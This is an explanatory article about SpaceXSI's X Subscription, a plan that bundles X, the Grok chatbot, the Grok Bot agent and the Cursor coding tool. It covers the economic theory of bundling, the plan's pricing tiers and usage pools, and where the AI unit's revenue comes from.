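# The X Subscription: how SpaceXSI sells a social network, a chatbot and a coding tool as one plan

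## The companies, the products and the economics of bundling

The X Subscription is a monthly plan from SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, the artificial intelligence unit of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX. It went on sale on 12 October 2026. A single payment of $0 to $200 a month, depending on the tier, covers paid features of the social network X, the Grok chatbot, an AI agent named Grok Bot and the coding tool Cursor. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Much of the plan's economics depends on the fact that an agent uses far more computing than a chat reply does.

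### Four products, one owner

X is the former Twitter, which Musk bought for $44 billion and took private in October 2022. Most people use it for free. Advertising, long its main source of income, has shrunk. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, cited SpaceX's share prospectus in reporting that X took in about $1.8 billion from advertisers in 2025, roughly 40% of Twitter's figure for 2021. X Premium is the network's older paid plan.

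Grok is both a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. It was the first product of xAI, the company Musk started in July 2023, and was bundled with an X subscription from the start. Teslarati's *X Premium Plus subscribers will get xAI's 'Grok' AI assistant* reported that the price of X's $16 plan would include it. The company has since moved Grok towards office work and programming. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the July 2026 model, Grok 4.5, as a coding and agent tool more than a consumer chatbot, and Quartz (2026) listed PowerPoint slides and Excel financial models among the things it can make.

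Grok Bot takes on whole jobs that the user describes in a chat window. It signs in to the user's other software and works across it from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. Several bots can run at once, with another bot managing them. According to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*, Grok Bot appears to be the first product to combine the work of xAI and Cursor.

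Cursor, made by the San Francisco startup Anysphere, started as an editor that completed a programmer's next few lines of code. It now runs agents that write and change software on request, using models from SpaceX or other companies. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November 2026.

These products came under one owner in stages. xAI bought X in March 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a merger that reportedly valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion (PYMNTS, *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*). In April, SpaceX agreed to a $10 billion collaboration with Cursor, with the right to buy it later in the year for $60 billion (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor*). SpaceX listed its shares in June in a then-record offering. Days later, it signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor entirely in stock (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn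 Cursor takeover official*). The purchase closed on 14 August and made Anysphere, Cursor's developer, a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

The combined plan came 59 days after that closing. Cursor contributed $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the closing and the end of September, according to *马斯克出手整合AI编程业务* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) that cites SpaceX's filings. All of that revenue came in before the plan existed, so it doesn't show how the plan is doing.

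### Why sell products together

Economists distinguish pure bundling, in which a seller offers only the package, from mixed bundling, in which customers can also buy the products separately. In a related practice called tying, the seller requires customers to buy one product in order to get another.

The modern theory of bundling began with the sale of old films to television. In the middle of the twentieth century, American distributors sold films to stations in blocks, and the Supreme Court struck the practice down on the reasoning that the owner of a popular film was using it to force a bad one on the buyer. The economist George Stigler objected in 1963 that a distributor gains nothing by this, since it could charge more for the popular film instead. He proposed that distributors sold blocks to earn more from stations that valued the films differently. Kobayashi (2005), in *Does Economics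 Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?*, retells the argument with two stations. One values a pair of films at 55 and 45, the other at 40 and 60. To sell both films to both stations separately, the distributor must charge the lower valuation for each, 40 and 45, and collects 170 in all. But each station values the pair at 100, so the distributor can sell the films as a block at that price and collect 200.

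The same arithmetic works for a coding tool and a social network. Suppose a developer would pay $20 a month for the coding tool and $6 for social features, while a frequent poster would pay $6 for the coding tool and $20 for social features. If the products are sold separately, the seller does best by charging $20 for each. Each customer then buys one product, and the seller collects $40. Both would buy a $26 bundle, which brings in $52. The extra $12 is the $6 the developer would pay for social features plus the $6 the poster would pay for the coding tool.

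The gain from bundling depends on the two buyers preferring different products. If one buyer values each product at $20 and the other values each at $6, the best bundle price is $40, only the first buyer pays it, and the seller earns no more than it would by selling the products separately.

| What the two buyers would pay (coding, social) | Best revenue, sold separately | Best revenue, sold as a bundle |
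|---|---|---|
| Developer $20, $6; poster $6, $20 | $40, at $20 per product | $52, at $26 |
| Keen buyer $20, $20; lukewarm buyer $6, $6 | $40, at $20 per product | $40, at $40 |

Opposite tastes help, but they are not necessary. McAfee, McMillan and Whinston (1989), in *Multiproduct Monopoly, Commodity Bundling, and Correlation of Values*, proved that mixed bundling beats separate sales even when a customer's taste for one product is unrelated to their taste for the other. Their proof starts from the best separate prices and adds a bundle priced at the sum of the two, which changes nothing. The seller then raises the price of social features alone by a few cents and keeps the bundle price the same. Among people who do not want the coding tool, some pay the extra cents and a few stop buying, and these effects cancel out because the original price was the best one. But some people who buy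 only social features value the coding tool at just under its price. Upgrading to the bundle now costs them a few cents less, so they switch. The seller earns the coding tool's profit margin on each person who switches, so it gains only if the tool's price is above the cost of providing it.

Stigler's explanation has held up less well as an account of the films themselves. Kobayashi reports a 1983 rebuttal by Roy Kenney and Benjamin Klein, who re-examined the facts of the case. Prices for the blocks varied from city to city. In cities with several stations, the distributor held auctions, which would have revealed what each station was willing to pay and removed the need to price films as a block. If Stigler were right, blocks should have been most common in towns with a single station, where an auction was impossible, yet distributors broke them up more often there. Kenney and Klein thought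 that blocks mainly saved everyone the trouble of inspecting and haggling over cheap late-night films. Kobayashi similarly argues that most bundles exist because selling things together is cheaper or more convenient, and that economists have neglected this motive because it is obvious. One account and one bill for X, Grok and Cursor may be worth something to SpaceXSI for that reason alone.

### When each customer costs money

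Stigler left out the cost of supplying the films. *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) includes costs, which changes the results considerably.

Suppose each person who uses the coding tool costs the seller c dollars a month in computing. If the products are sold separately, only the developer uses the coding tool, and the seller earns 40 − c dollars. If they are bundled, two people use it, and the seller earns 52 − 2c dollars. The bundle earns more only if c is below 12.

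The seller starts losing money on the poster's coding before that point, once c passes the $6 that the poster would pay for it. Between $6 and $12 the bundle still beats separate sales, but only because the developer's extra $6 for social features covers the loss. The seller does better by offering the bundle at $26 and the social features alone at just under $20. The developer then takes the bundle, the poster takes the social features, and the seller earns about 46 − c. That is more than the pure bundle earns at any c above $6, and about $6 more than separate sales earn at any c.

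Adams and Yellen use an example with four buyers, which Kobayashi reproduces, to show why a seller might offer products both as a bundle and separately. Each buyer values the pair at 100 in total, but they split it differently: 90 and 10, 60 and 40, 45 and 55, and 10 and 90. The products cost 20 and 30 to make. Separate sales earn a profit of at most 140, and selling only the bundle earns 200, although two buyers then receive a product they value at 10 that cost 20 or 30 to make. Mixed bundling, which also offers each product alone, lets those two buy only the product they value at 90, and profit rises to 230. McAfee and colleagues show more generally that a seller who also offers each product alone, at the bundle price minus the cost of the product left out, never does worse than by selling only the bundle.

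These worries matter less for software, because another copy costs almost nothing. *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) analyzes bundles of many products when that cost is zero. It is hard to guess what one person would pay for a horoscope or a sports page. Across a hundred such items, high and low valuations average out, so most people value the whole bundle at close to the mean and a single price can attract nearly all of them. If valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and how much a buyer values one item is unrelated to how much they value another, a bundle of 100 items earns at least 79% of everything buyers would have been willing to pay.

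SpaceXSI's plan has four main products, and a bundle that small isn't guaranteed to earn more than its products would separately. Bakos and Brynjolfsson give an example in which a bundle of two products earns less. Nine people in ten value each product at $10, and the tenth values it at $1. Sold alone at $10, each product earns an average of $9 per person. A $20 bundle sells only to the 81% of people who value both products at $10, so it earns an average of $8.10 per product per person.

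They also calculated the cost at which a bundle becomes unprofitable. If customers' valuations are spread evenly up to a maximum, a cost per user of 14% of that maximum is enough to make a two-product bundle unprofitable. For a very large bundle, the figure is 41%. If 99% of customers have no use for any given product, a cost of 0.41% of the maximum is enough. The market for a coding tool on a social network is probably closer to this second case, since most people who post do not program. If the most any customer would pay were $200 a month, 0.41% would be 82 cents.

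That comparison is somewhat too harsh on SpaceXSI. In the economic model, the seller bears the cost for everyone who buys the bundle, whether or not they use it, as a maker of physical goods would. But a subscriber who never opens Cursor costs SpaceXSI almost nothing. Use is expensive because an AI model takes up chips and electricity every time it answers, and an agent may call the model many times in one task. So c rises with use, and a flat monthly price appeals most to the heaviest users. A spreadsheet maker never had this problem, because its heaviest users cost it about as much as its lightest.

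The terms of Grok Bot reflect this. Constellation Research reported that a subscription covers a weekly amount of use, after which the customer pays by the token, a small unit of text. This allowance caps c. Cursor's costs were a known concern before the sale, and Nusca quoted a Fortune colleague who said the company would have to "get its unit economics majorly in order" to list its shares. Unit economics here means what the company earns from each customer after the cost of serving them. When it announced the completed purchase, Cursor (2026) promised models that are cheaper to run, thanks to SpaceX's supply of chips. That would lower c directly, but it is still only an aim.

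Bakos and Brynjolfsson also show that one bundle at one price works badly when one group of customers values everything more highly than another, as businesses tend to compared with households. The reason is the same as for the keen and lukewarm buyers above. The two economists propose a menu of bundles at different prices, so that customers can choose the one that suits them. The five tiers of The X Subscription, from Free to Ultra, are such a menu.

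### Customers who would not buy the parts

Outside academic journals, the best-known case for bundles comes from Shishir Mehrotra, who ran YouTube's products at Google, founded the software company Coda and joined the board of Spotify. In *Four Myths of Bundling*, he sorts a product's potential customers into SuperFans, CasualFans and NonFans. A SuperFan would pay the full separate price and take the trouble to find the product. A CasualFan would get some value from it but is unwilling to do at least one of those things. A NonFan gets no value from it or would rather not have it.

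Products sold separately reach only their SuperFans. In a bundle, each person pays for the product they love and gets the rest as a bonus. Mehrotra's chapter *Myth 1. Bundling is bad for consumers* attributes the whole gain to the CasualFans the bundle adds. In the worked example, the $12 gain comes from CasualFans. The developer is a SuperFan of coding and a CasualFan of social features, and the poster is the reverse.

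A bundle should therefore join products whose SuperFans are different people but whose CasualFans overlap, as Mehrotra argues in *Myth 4. The best bundles are narrow and have very similar products*. The example there is cage fighting, which would do better bundled with knitting than with boxing. X and Cursor fit together better than they seem to, because heavy posters and heavy programmers are mostly different people. It is less certain that their CasualFans overlap. Plenty of people on X might occasionally ask a chatbot a question if it came with their plan, but how many would casually use a programming tool is much less clear. If very few would, then most of X's users are NonFans of Cursor, and including it gains the seller little from them.

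Mehrotra's definition of a CasualFan also includes people who would pay for a product but never get round to looking for it. Stigler's theory leaves these people out because it assumes that buyers already know every product and what it is worth to them. They may be the more promising group for SpaceXSI, since X can show Grok and Cursor to users who have never thought of visiting a separate website for them.

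Mehrotra's argument is weaker for AI because of cost. He imagines a bundle of seven billion products, one perfect for each person on Earth. If nobody cared for anyone else's product, he reasons, the bundle would do no worse than separate sales, and any casual interest would be pure gain. That is about right for television channels, but casual use of an AI agent adds computing costs. If a poster gets $6 worth of enjoyment from trying the coding tool, that is a gain if the computing costs $2 and a loss if it costs $10.

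Mehrotra also proposes measuring each part's contribution by the share of subscribers who would cancel if the seller removed it. The measure is meant for dividing revenue among the companies in a bundle, and SpaceXSI has little to divide because it owns all the main parts. It would still be a better guide than usage to whether Cursor keeps people who post on X paying for the plan, because agents can generate enormous usage among people who would have bought the coding tool anyway.

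### Bundles that keep rivals out

A seller may also bundle to hurt competitors. Economists at the University of Chicago long held that this could not work. Suppose a company has a monopoly on social features that a customer values at $20 and that cost nothing to supply. Anyone can supply a coding tool at its cost of $10. If the company sells the two only as a bundle, the customer will pay at most $30, because the coding tool is available elsewhere for $10. The company spends $10 supplying the tool and keeps $20, the same amount it would have earned from the social features alone.

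Whinston (1989) found the gap in this reasoning in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, a working paper that was published as an article the next year and is much cited. The reasoning relies on the assumption that the second market is perfectly competitive, with rivals who can sell any quantity at the same unit cost. If a rival instead has large fixed costs, such as development costs, it needs enough sales to cover them. A monopolist that sells its prized product only together with the coding tool earns nothing on the prized product unless it also sells the tool, so it has reason to price the package aggressively. The rival then loses too many sales to cover its fixed costs and leaves the market. Prices may then rise, and customers have less choice.

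In Whinston's simplest model, where all customers value the monopoly product equally, tying drives rivals out only if the monopolist commits itself to the tie, for instance by designing the products so that they cannot be separated. A pricing decision that it could reverse next month has no such effect. Tying also fails to drive rivals out if many customers in the second market care little for the monopoly product.

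Nalebuff (2004), in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, considered a company with market power in two products and a newcomer with only one. A customer who wants both products and already has the bundle saves nothing by ignoring half of it, so they will buy the newcomer's product only if adding it to the bundle is worth its full price. Bundling therefore lets the company defend both products without cutting the price of each, and Nalebuff found that this protection was worth far more to the company than the gain Stigler described. Nalebuff's related paper, *Competing Against Bundles*, showed that the advantage over single-product rivals grows with the number of products when those products complement one another, and offered this as part of the reason Microsoft Office beat older, well-established competitors.

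Bakos and Brynjolfsson add that a weaker product inside a bundle can take a larger market share than a better one outside it. This possibility is relevant to SpaceXSI, whose Grok 4.5 did not outperform the largest recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a July Quartz article citing Axios.

The exclusion story, however, seems a poor fit for The X Subscription. These models start from a company with a monopoly, or something near it, in at least one product, and Kobayashi complains that hardly anyone has checked what happens to their predictions when that assumption is relaxed. The only part of the plan that might qualify is X, whose users cannot take their followers elsewhere. Under Whinston's condition, exclusion would then depend on how much programmers value paid features on X. A programmer who never posts gives up nothing by choosing a rival's coding tool, and OpenAI and Anthropic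 do not depend on X's heaviest posters to cover their fixed costs.

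## The X Subscription: what it includes and what it costs

The five tiers differ mostly in how much AI use they include. SpaceXSI's launch announcement, *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), gives the amount as a multiple of the allowance on Plus, the cheapest paid tier.

| Tier | Per month | Per year | AI allowance | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | – | Limited | Some chat and coding; standard X |
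| Plus | $8 | $80 | Base | Voice; Cursor with SpaceXSI's own models; checkmark, creator tools and fewer ads on X |
| Premium | $30 | $300 | 4 times Plus | Grok Bot, video, cloud coding agents, paid access to third-party models; almost no ads on X |
| Super | $100 | $1,000 | 15 times Plus | Sharper video; priority at busy times |
| Ultra | $200 | $2,000 | 50 times Plus | Earliest access to new products and models |

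The features change most between Plus and Premium. Plus subscribers can use Cursor's coding agent only at fixed settings. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists these as medium effort, no fast mode and a 256,000-token limit on how much text the newest model, Grok 4.7, can take in at once. Plus also lacks Grok Bot, automatic code review and agents that run in the cloud. Above Premium, customers mostly pay for quantity, and the X features stay the same.

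On the plan's sales page, *Pricing*, SpaceXSI recommends Plus for people who post a lot and use little AI, Premium for newcomers to AI, and Super for people who run agents every day. Some perks are unrelated to AI. Even Plus includes 3% cashback and, for customers who set up direct deposit, 6% interest through X Money, the network's payment service.

### How the usage pool works

Each paid subscriber gets one weekly allowance of AI use, shared across Grok's chat, voice, image and video tools, Grok Bot and Cursor. In Cursor, it covers Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own coding model. Some models and tasks use up the allowance faster than others. According to *Grok Pricing 2026*, a buyer's guide from a software vendor (Leviim, 2026), a chat message uses little of it and a long video or coding task uses far more.

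A subscriber who uses up the pool can wait for the next refill, move up a tier or buy prepaid credit, which SpaceXSI calls a top-up. Cursor charges usage against the credit by the token. Grok 4.7's basic rates are $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Subscribers can set a monthly cap on this extra spending. Credit lasts 365 days, but unused allowance does not carry over to the next week, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*.

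SpaceXSI presents the weekly refill as a protection, since one heavy day cannot use up a month's allowance. But it disadvantages people who work in bursts. A programmer who codes one week a month can use only that week's allowance, a little under a quarter of the month's total. Cursor's older plans had monthly pools, so the same programmer could have used the whole month's allowance in that week.

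### Paying for other companies' models

Cursor also offers models from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, but only on the Premium tier and above. The monthly fee doesn't cover these models. Subscribers pay for every request from prepaid credit, at the model's API list price, which is the published rate for developers who call it directly. In November these rates ranged from $0.50 to $40 per million output tokens, depending on the model.

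The price of a request depends on more than the model shown in Cursor's menu. If the subscriber lets Cursor choose the model automatically, the request draws on the pool even when a third-party model answers it. An agent can also pass part of a job to a subagent, a helper that may run a third-party model while the menu still shows Grok. Cursor bills that part at the third-party rate. Subscribers can avoid using prepaid credit by connecting their own account with another AI company, which then bills them directly.

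This is a big change from Cursor's older plans, which included some use of third-party models. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *How much usage is available on the $200 subscription?*, the included usage was $20 on the $20 Pro plan, $70 on the $60 Pro+ plan and $400 on the $200 Ultra plan. An Ultra customer who spent the full $400 on third-party models would now pay $200 for the new Ultra tier and $400 for credit, a total of $600 for the same work. On the same assumption, a Pro customer's bill would rise from $20 to $50.

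Customers may have lost less in October than these sums suggest. Cursor had already removed a promise of "at least $20" of third-party use from its documentation on 24 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), although the older plans still included some third-party use.

### What a dollar buys

If the Plus allowance counts as one unit, the tiers compare as follows.

| Tier | Price | Units | Units per dollar | Units per extra dollar, compared with the tier below |
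|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $8 | 1 | 0.125 | – |
| Premium | $30 | 4 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Super | $100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.157 |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The volume discount is small for plans up to Super, which gives 20% more allowance per dollar than Plus. Ultra costs twice as much as Super and gives 3.3 times the allowance. At Premium's rate, Ultra's 50 units would cost $375.

Ultra is a bargain only for people who use most of it. A subscriber who needs 20 units a month has to buy Ultra, since Super stops at 15, and pays $10 for each unit they use, which is more than on Plus. Ultra costs less per unit than a fully used Super plan only when the subscriber uses more than 30 units a month.

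This pricing carries a risk for SpaceXSI because its computing costs rise with use. An Ultra subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays $4 a unit, half of what a Plus subscriber pays. The company may expect most Ultra subscribers to leave much of their allowance unused. It may also have set the allowance with competitors in mind, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell plans at about the same price.

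### How big is a unit?

SpaceXSI has not published the size of the Plus allowance, so a buyer cannot tell how much work any tier covers. Leviim looked for a figure in messages, images or seconds of video on 25 October and found none. In late November, neither the sales page nor Cursor's documentation gave one. Subscribers can see what percentage of their pool they have used, but that doesn't help someone choose a tier.

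The older plans were also vague about usage limits. In another forum thread, *Question about First-party models pool limits between Pro, Pro Plus, and Ultra*, Cursor's staff said that higher plans included more use of the company's own models but that they did not publish the exact multiple. Amplifying's *grok build*, a July profile of xAI's command-line coding tool of the same name, also found no published quotas.

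*Cursor Pro and SuperGrok usage comparison*, an August blog post, reports one user's measurements for Grok 4.5: about 716 million tokens a month on Cursor Pro and 988 million on SuperGrok, the standalone chatbot plan. SpaceXSI promises at least twice as much coding use of its own models as on the comparable Cursor plan, and it treats Premium as the counterpart of Cursor Pro. If the Cursor Pro figure is right, a rough estimate is that Premium covers at least 1.43 billion tokens a month and Plus about 360 million.

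The count of 716 million tokens is so high partly because a coding agent sends much of the same material back to the model at every step, and each repeat counts. Developers pay a reduced rate for repeated input, which is $0.30 per million tokens for Grok 4.5. Even if all 716 million tokens qualified for that rate, they would cost $215 through the API, compared with $20 for the plan. List prices don't show what it costs to provide the service, and one user's count is thin evidence, but the size of the gap suggests that heavy subscribers were getting far more tokens than the same money would have bought through the API.

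SpaceXSI also claims that each new tier gives more usage per dollar than the plan it replaces. For coding with its own models, this follows from its promise to double usage. Premium costs one and a half times as much as Cursor Pro, so twice the usage is a third more per dollar. Super costs $100 where Pro+ cost $60, so it gives 20% more per dollar. The top tier still costs $200, so its subscribers get at least twice the usage per dollar. These figures exclude the third-party use that the older plans included.

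### Did Premium replace $90 of plans?

SpaceXSI describes the Premium tier as "the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro, and X Premium+, previously $90/month combined". The three separate prices do add up to $90. SuperGrok cost $30 a month, as Tech.co's *What Is Grok AI and How Much Does it Cost?* reported in July, and Cursor Pro cost $20. X Premium+, the social network's top plan, cost $40, a price set after the release of the Grok 3 model, according to Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release*.

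But few people had any reason to buy all three, because X Premium+ already included SuperGrok. shareallai's *AI Subscription Comparisons*, a reseller's guide from April, listed SuperGrok among the benefits of X Premium+. Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot* is consistent with this, since it let customers unlock Grok Bot with either plan. Someone who wanted everything could therefore have bought X Premium+ and Cursor Pro for $60 a month. The Premium tier saves that person $30 a month, or half, rather than the two-thirds that the company's figure implies.

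Customers who wanted only one product fared differently.

| What a new customer wants | Before the launch | Since the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A checkmark and fewer ads on X | X Premium, $8 | Plus, $8 |
| The full Grok chatbot | SuperGrok, $30 | Premium, $30 |
| Cursor with cloud agents | Cursor Pro, $20 | Premium, $30 |
| X with almost no ads, and Grok | X Premium+, $40 | Premium, $30 |
| All of these | X Premium+ and Cursor Pro, $60 | Premium, $30 |

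A programmer with no interest in X or Grok pays 50% more than before, unless the restricted version of Cursor in the $8 tier is enough. The heaviest chatbot users may have gained, because Ultra costs $200 and SuperGrok Heavy, the old top plan for Grok, cost $300. But SpaceXSI has not stated the two plans' allowances in the same units, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Ultra matches the old plan.

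The claim also covers features but not how much customers can use them. SuperGrok and Cursor Pro had separate allowances, which add up to about 1.7 billion tokens a month by the blog post's figures. SpaceXSI's promise implies at least 1.43 billion for Premium, so a person who used up both old allowances cannot be sure of getting as much from the new plan.

### Can new customers still buy the products separately?

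The day after the launch, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *X Launches Unified Subscription Bundling Grok, Cursor and Premium* that the company had not clarified whether it would keep selling Cursor on its own. Cursor's older plans now "aren't available to new customers", according to its *Pricing and plans*. Leviim found that the SuperGrok plans had also closed to new customers and that X Premium had become part of the combined plan.

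New individual subscribers can't buy the parts of The X Subscription separately. Developers can still pay by the token to use Grok models in their own software through the API, and SpaceXSI bills them separately for this even if they subscribe.

The Plus tier serves much of the purpose of a separate social plan. It costs the same as the old X Premium, and its small allowance limits how much computing someone who mainly posts can use. This makes it less odd that SpaceXSI sells the products only as a bundle, even though also selling them separately usually earns more when one of them is expensive to supply.

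No tier offers the reverse, full use of Cursor without X. SpaceXSI probably loses little by not offering it. Under the rule that McAfee and colleagues proved, the seller would price such a plan at the bundle price minus the cost of supplying the X features. A checkmark costs almost nothing to supply, and the main cost is the revenue lost from ads that X no longer shows these subscribers. A version of Premium without X would therefore cost close to $30.

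### Terms for existing subscribers, teams and enterprises

People who already paid for SuperGrok, Cursor or X Premium can keep their plan, price and features. Existing Cursor customers can also move between its older plans, for example from Pro to Pro+. Subscribers who switch to the combined plan get a refund for the unused part of their old one, but they can never switch back. A Cursor customer who relies on the included third-party use has good reason to work out the new bill before switching.

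The refund is less certain for people who subscribed through an app store. SpaceXSI cancels a plan bought through Apple and requests a refund, but Apple decides whether to pay it, Leviim reports. Google Play customers have to check whether their old plan is still due to renew and, if so, cancel it themselves. Subscribers can attach only a personal X account, so a company cannot use the plan for its corporate account.

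Teams can mix Premium, Super and Ultra seats at the individual prices, but cannot buy Plus. Each member gets their own weekly pool. The cheapest seat costs $30, down from $40 on Cursor's team plan, and SpaceXSI says it includes three times more coding usage. The next seat up costs $100, down from $120. Teams also get central billing and a single company login.

Teams pay more than individuals for third-party models, because Cursor adds $0.25 per million tokens to the list price of all but the cheapest ones. The surcharge applies even when a team connects its own account with another AI company. Enterprises negotiate prices and share one usage allowance among their staff, so one person's unused share can go to a colleague.

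SpaceXSI had not changed the prices or the multiples by 25 November, about six weeks after the launch. Some customers have paid less than the listed prices at first. In late October, Leviim saw an offer of half off the first month on Premium, Super and Ultra.

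## X as a sales channel for Grok

The X Subscription offers Grok and Cursor to people who came to X to read and post. xAI had been selling Grok through X for almost three years before the plan launched, which provides some evidence on whether such people pay for AI.

### From paid perk to free chatbot

Grok began in November 2023 as a perk for people who paid for X. Later xAI gave everyone on X a limited version for free and sold fuller access separately as SuperGrok. By mid-2026 there was also a cheaper plan, SuperGrok Lite, and one with more access, SuperGrok Heavy.

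Grok had been a reason to pay for X. Once Grok was free, X supplied it with users, some of whom might pay later. This model is known as freemium. Vineet Kumar of Purdue University told Fortune that it has a built-in difficulty, because a generous free version attracts more users but gives them less reason to upgrade (Osmonbekov 2026, *Top analyst*).

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended share prospectus from June 2026, calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for the company's AI. Distribution means access to customers, and the data are the roughly 350 million posts a day that Grok can draw on. The combined plan goes back to a single payment for X and Grok, as in 2023, but keeps the free version.

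### Users and subscribers in March 2026

Social Media Today collected the user and subscriber counts from SpaceX's prospectus. They date from March 2026, about seven months before the combined plan.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of X or Grok | 550 million | – |
| Monthly users of Grok | 117 million | 21% of all users |
| X Premium subscribers, including X Premium+ | 4.4 million | 0.8% of all users |
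| SuperGrok subscribers, all versions | 1.9 million | 1.6% of Grok users |

SpaceX's figure of 550 million covers users of X and Grok together, counting people who use both only once, but Social Media Today treats it as the number of X users. Some of the 117 million may use only the Grok app or website, so at most 21% of X's users try Grok. If 30 million people used only Grok, for example, the share would be 87 million out of 520 million, or 17%. The same correction slightly raises the share of X's users who pay for X, to about 1% at most.

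The 1.6% figure probably understates the share of Grok users who pay for it. X Premium+ included SuperGrok, but its subscribers are counted in the 4.4 million, not the 1.9 million, and SpaceX did not split the 4.4 million by plan. If all of them used and paid for Grok, the combined 6.3 million subscribers would be 5.4% of Grok's users. The true rate is between 1.6% and 5.4%, and probably closer to 1.6%, because X Premium+ cost five times as much as ordinary X Premium.

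These counts are also generous, because SpaceX includes anyone with a registered account who used either service at least once in 30 days. Someone who tapped the Grok button once in March to check a claim in a post counts as a Grok user, but is unlikely to buy a coding agent.

Monthly users rose from 520 million in December 2025 to 550 million in March 2026. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions was $365 million higher in 2025 than in 2024, an average gain of about $91 million a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $177 million higher than a year earlier. So X was selling more subscriptions well before Cursor joined the offer, though from a small base.

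### Compared with ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each have several times as many users as Grok. The gap with ChatGPT is wider than it looks from the published counts, because OpenAI usually reports weekly users, while Google and SpaceX report monthly users. A weekly count leaves out people who use the chatbot only once or twice a month.

Conversion, the share of users who pay, is also higher at ChatGPT. Osmonbekov put it at roughly 5% in 2025, about three times the 1.6% for SuperGrok. The gap narrows because Grok's figure leaves out X Premium+ subscribers, and because the 5% may refer to weekly rather than monthly users. If it does, and three-quarters of ChatGPT's monthly users visit in any given week, the monthly rate is under 4%. Grok still appears to be behind, but perhaps by a factor of two rather than three.

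The difference is much larger among businesses. Osmonbekov cites adoption rates of 3% for xAI and 40% each for OpenAI and Anthropic, using figures from Ramp, which tracks companies' use of AI. This comparison may be more worrying for a plan that includes a coding tool, since many programmers use whatever their employer pays for. The figures date from June, before SpaceX owned Cursor or released Grok 4.5.

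### What an upgrade is worth

If 5% of X Premium's 4.4 million subscribers moved from the $8 plan to the $30 Premium tier, 220,000 people would each pay $22 more a month, or about $58 million more a year in total. The table compares this with more ambitious outcomes.

| What happens | People | Added revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of X Premium subscribers go from $8 to $30 | 220,000 | $58 million |
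| All X Premium subscribers go from $8 to $30 | 4.4 million | $1.16 billion |
| Another 1% of all monthly users start paying $8 | 5.5 million | $528 million |
| Paying Grok users rise from 1.6% to 5%, the new ones at $30 | 3.95 million | $1.42 billion |

Cursor's $608 million of third-quarter revenue came in over 48 days, which is nearly $13 million a day, or about $4.6 billion a year at the same pace. The $58 million from the first row is less than five days of Cursor's revenue. Even if every X Premium subscriber upgraded, the gain would be about a quarter of what Cursor already earns. X's existing subscribers are too few to matter much, so the channel has to turn large numbers of free users into customers to be important to SpaceX.

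The first two rows also assume that everyone starts at $8. X Premium+ subscribers who switch to the Premium tier pay $10 a month less. If 484,000 of them switched (11% of all X Premium subscribers), the lost revenue would cancel out the gain from the 220,000 upgrades. People who paid separately for X Premium and SuperGrok, at $38 a month together, also save money by switching, so the customers who already paid the most have the clearest reason to take up the new plan.

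None of these sums is profit. According to SpaceX's prospectus, infrastructure and cloud computing costs rose by $412 million in 2025 because of higher subscriber revenue, while subscription revenue rose by only $365 million. On those figures, each extra dollar from subscribers came with about $1.13 in extra infrastructure and computing costs.

In the first quarter of 2026, by contrast, subscription revenue grew by $177 million while the AI unit's total cost of revenue grew by only $5 million. The company named payments to people who post on X and payment processing as the main increases. Serving each subscriber may have become far cheaper, but the small increase may also depend on how SpaceX divides its chips between research and customers. The unit's research costs rose by $1.47 billion in the same quarter, mostly for chips.

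### Where the AI unit's money comes from

Most of the growth in SpaceX's AI unit in 2026 has little to do with X. The unit's revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter to $2.56 billion in the second and $7.56 billion in the third, when it overtook Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

The main cause is that SpaceX began renting out its data centres. It signed contracts with Anthropic in May and Google in June, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Both companies make models that compete with Grok. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that such agreements supplied $1.6 billion of the unit's $2.56 billion revenue in the second quarter. One unnamed customer, probably Anthropic according to The Next Web, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue,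 or about $1.5 billion. Anthropic's contract is worth $15 billion a year, according to Social Media Today, or $3.75 billion a quarter when payments run at the full rate.

SpaceX's AI segment had third-quarter revenue of $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from everything else, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX attributed the revenue growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, in that order.

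Renting out computing probably brought in at least two-thirds of the unit's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. This estimate subtracts Cursor's $608 million from the total and assumes that revenue from advertising, subscriptions, data licensing and the unit's other business doubled from $960 million in the second quarter. Doubling in three months would be remarkable, and if those businesses grew more slowly, the share from renting was higher.

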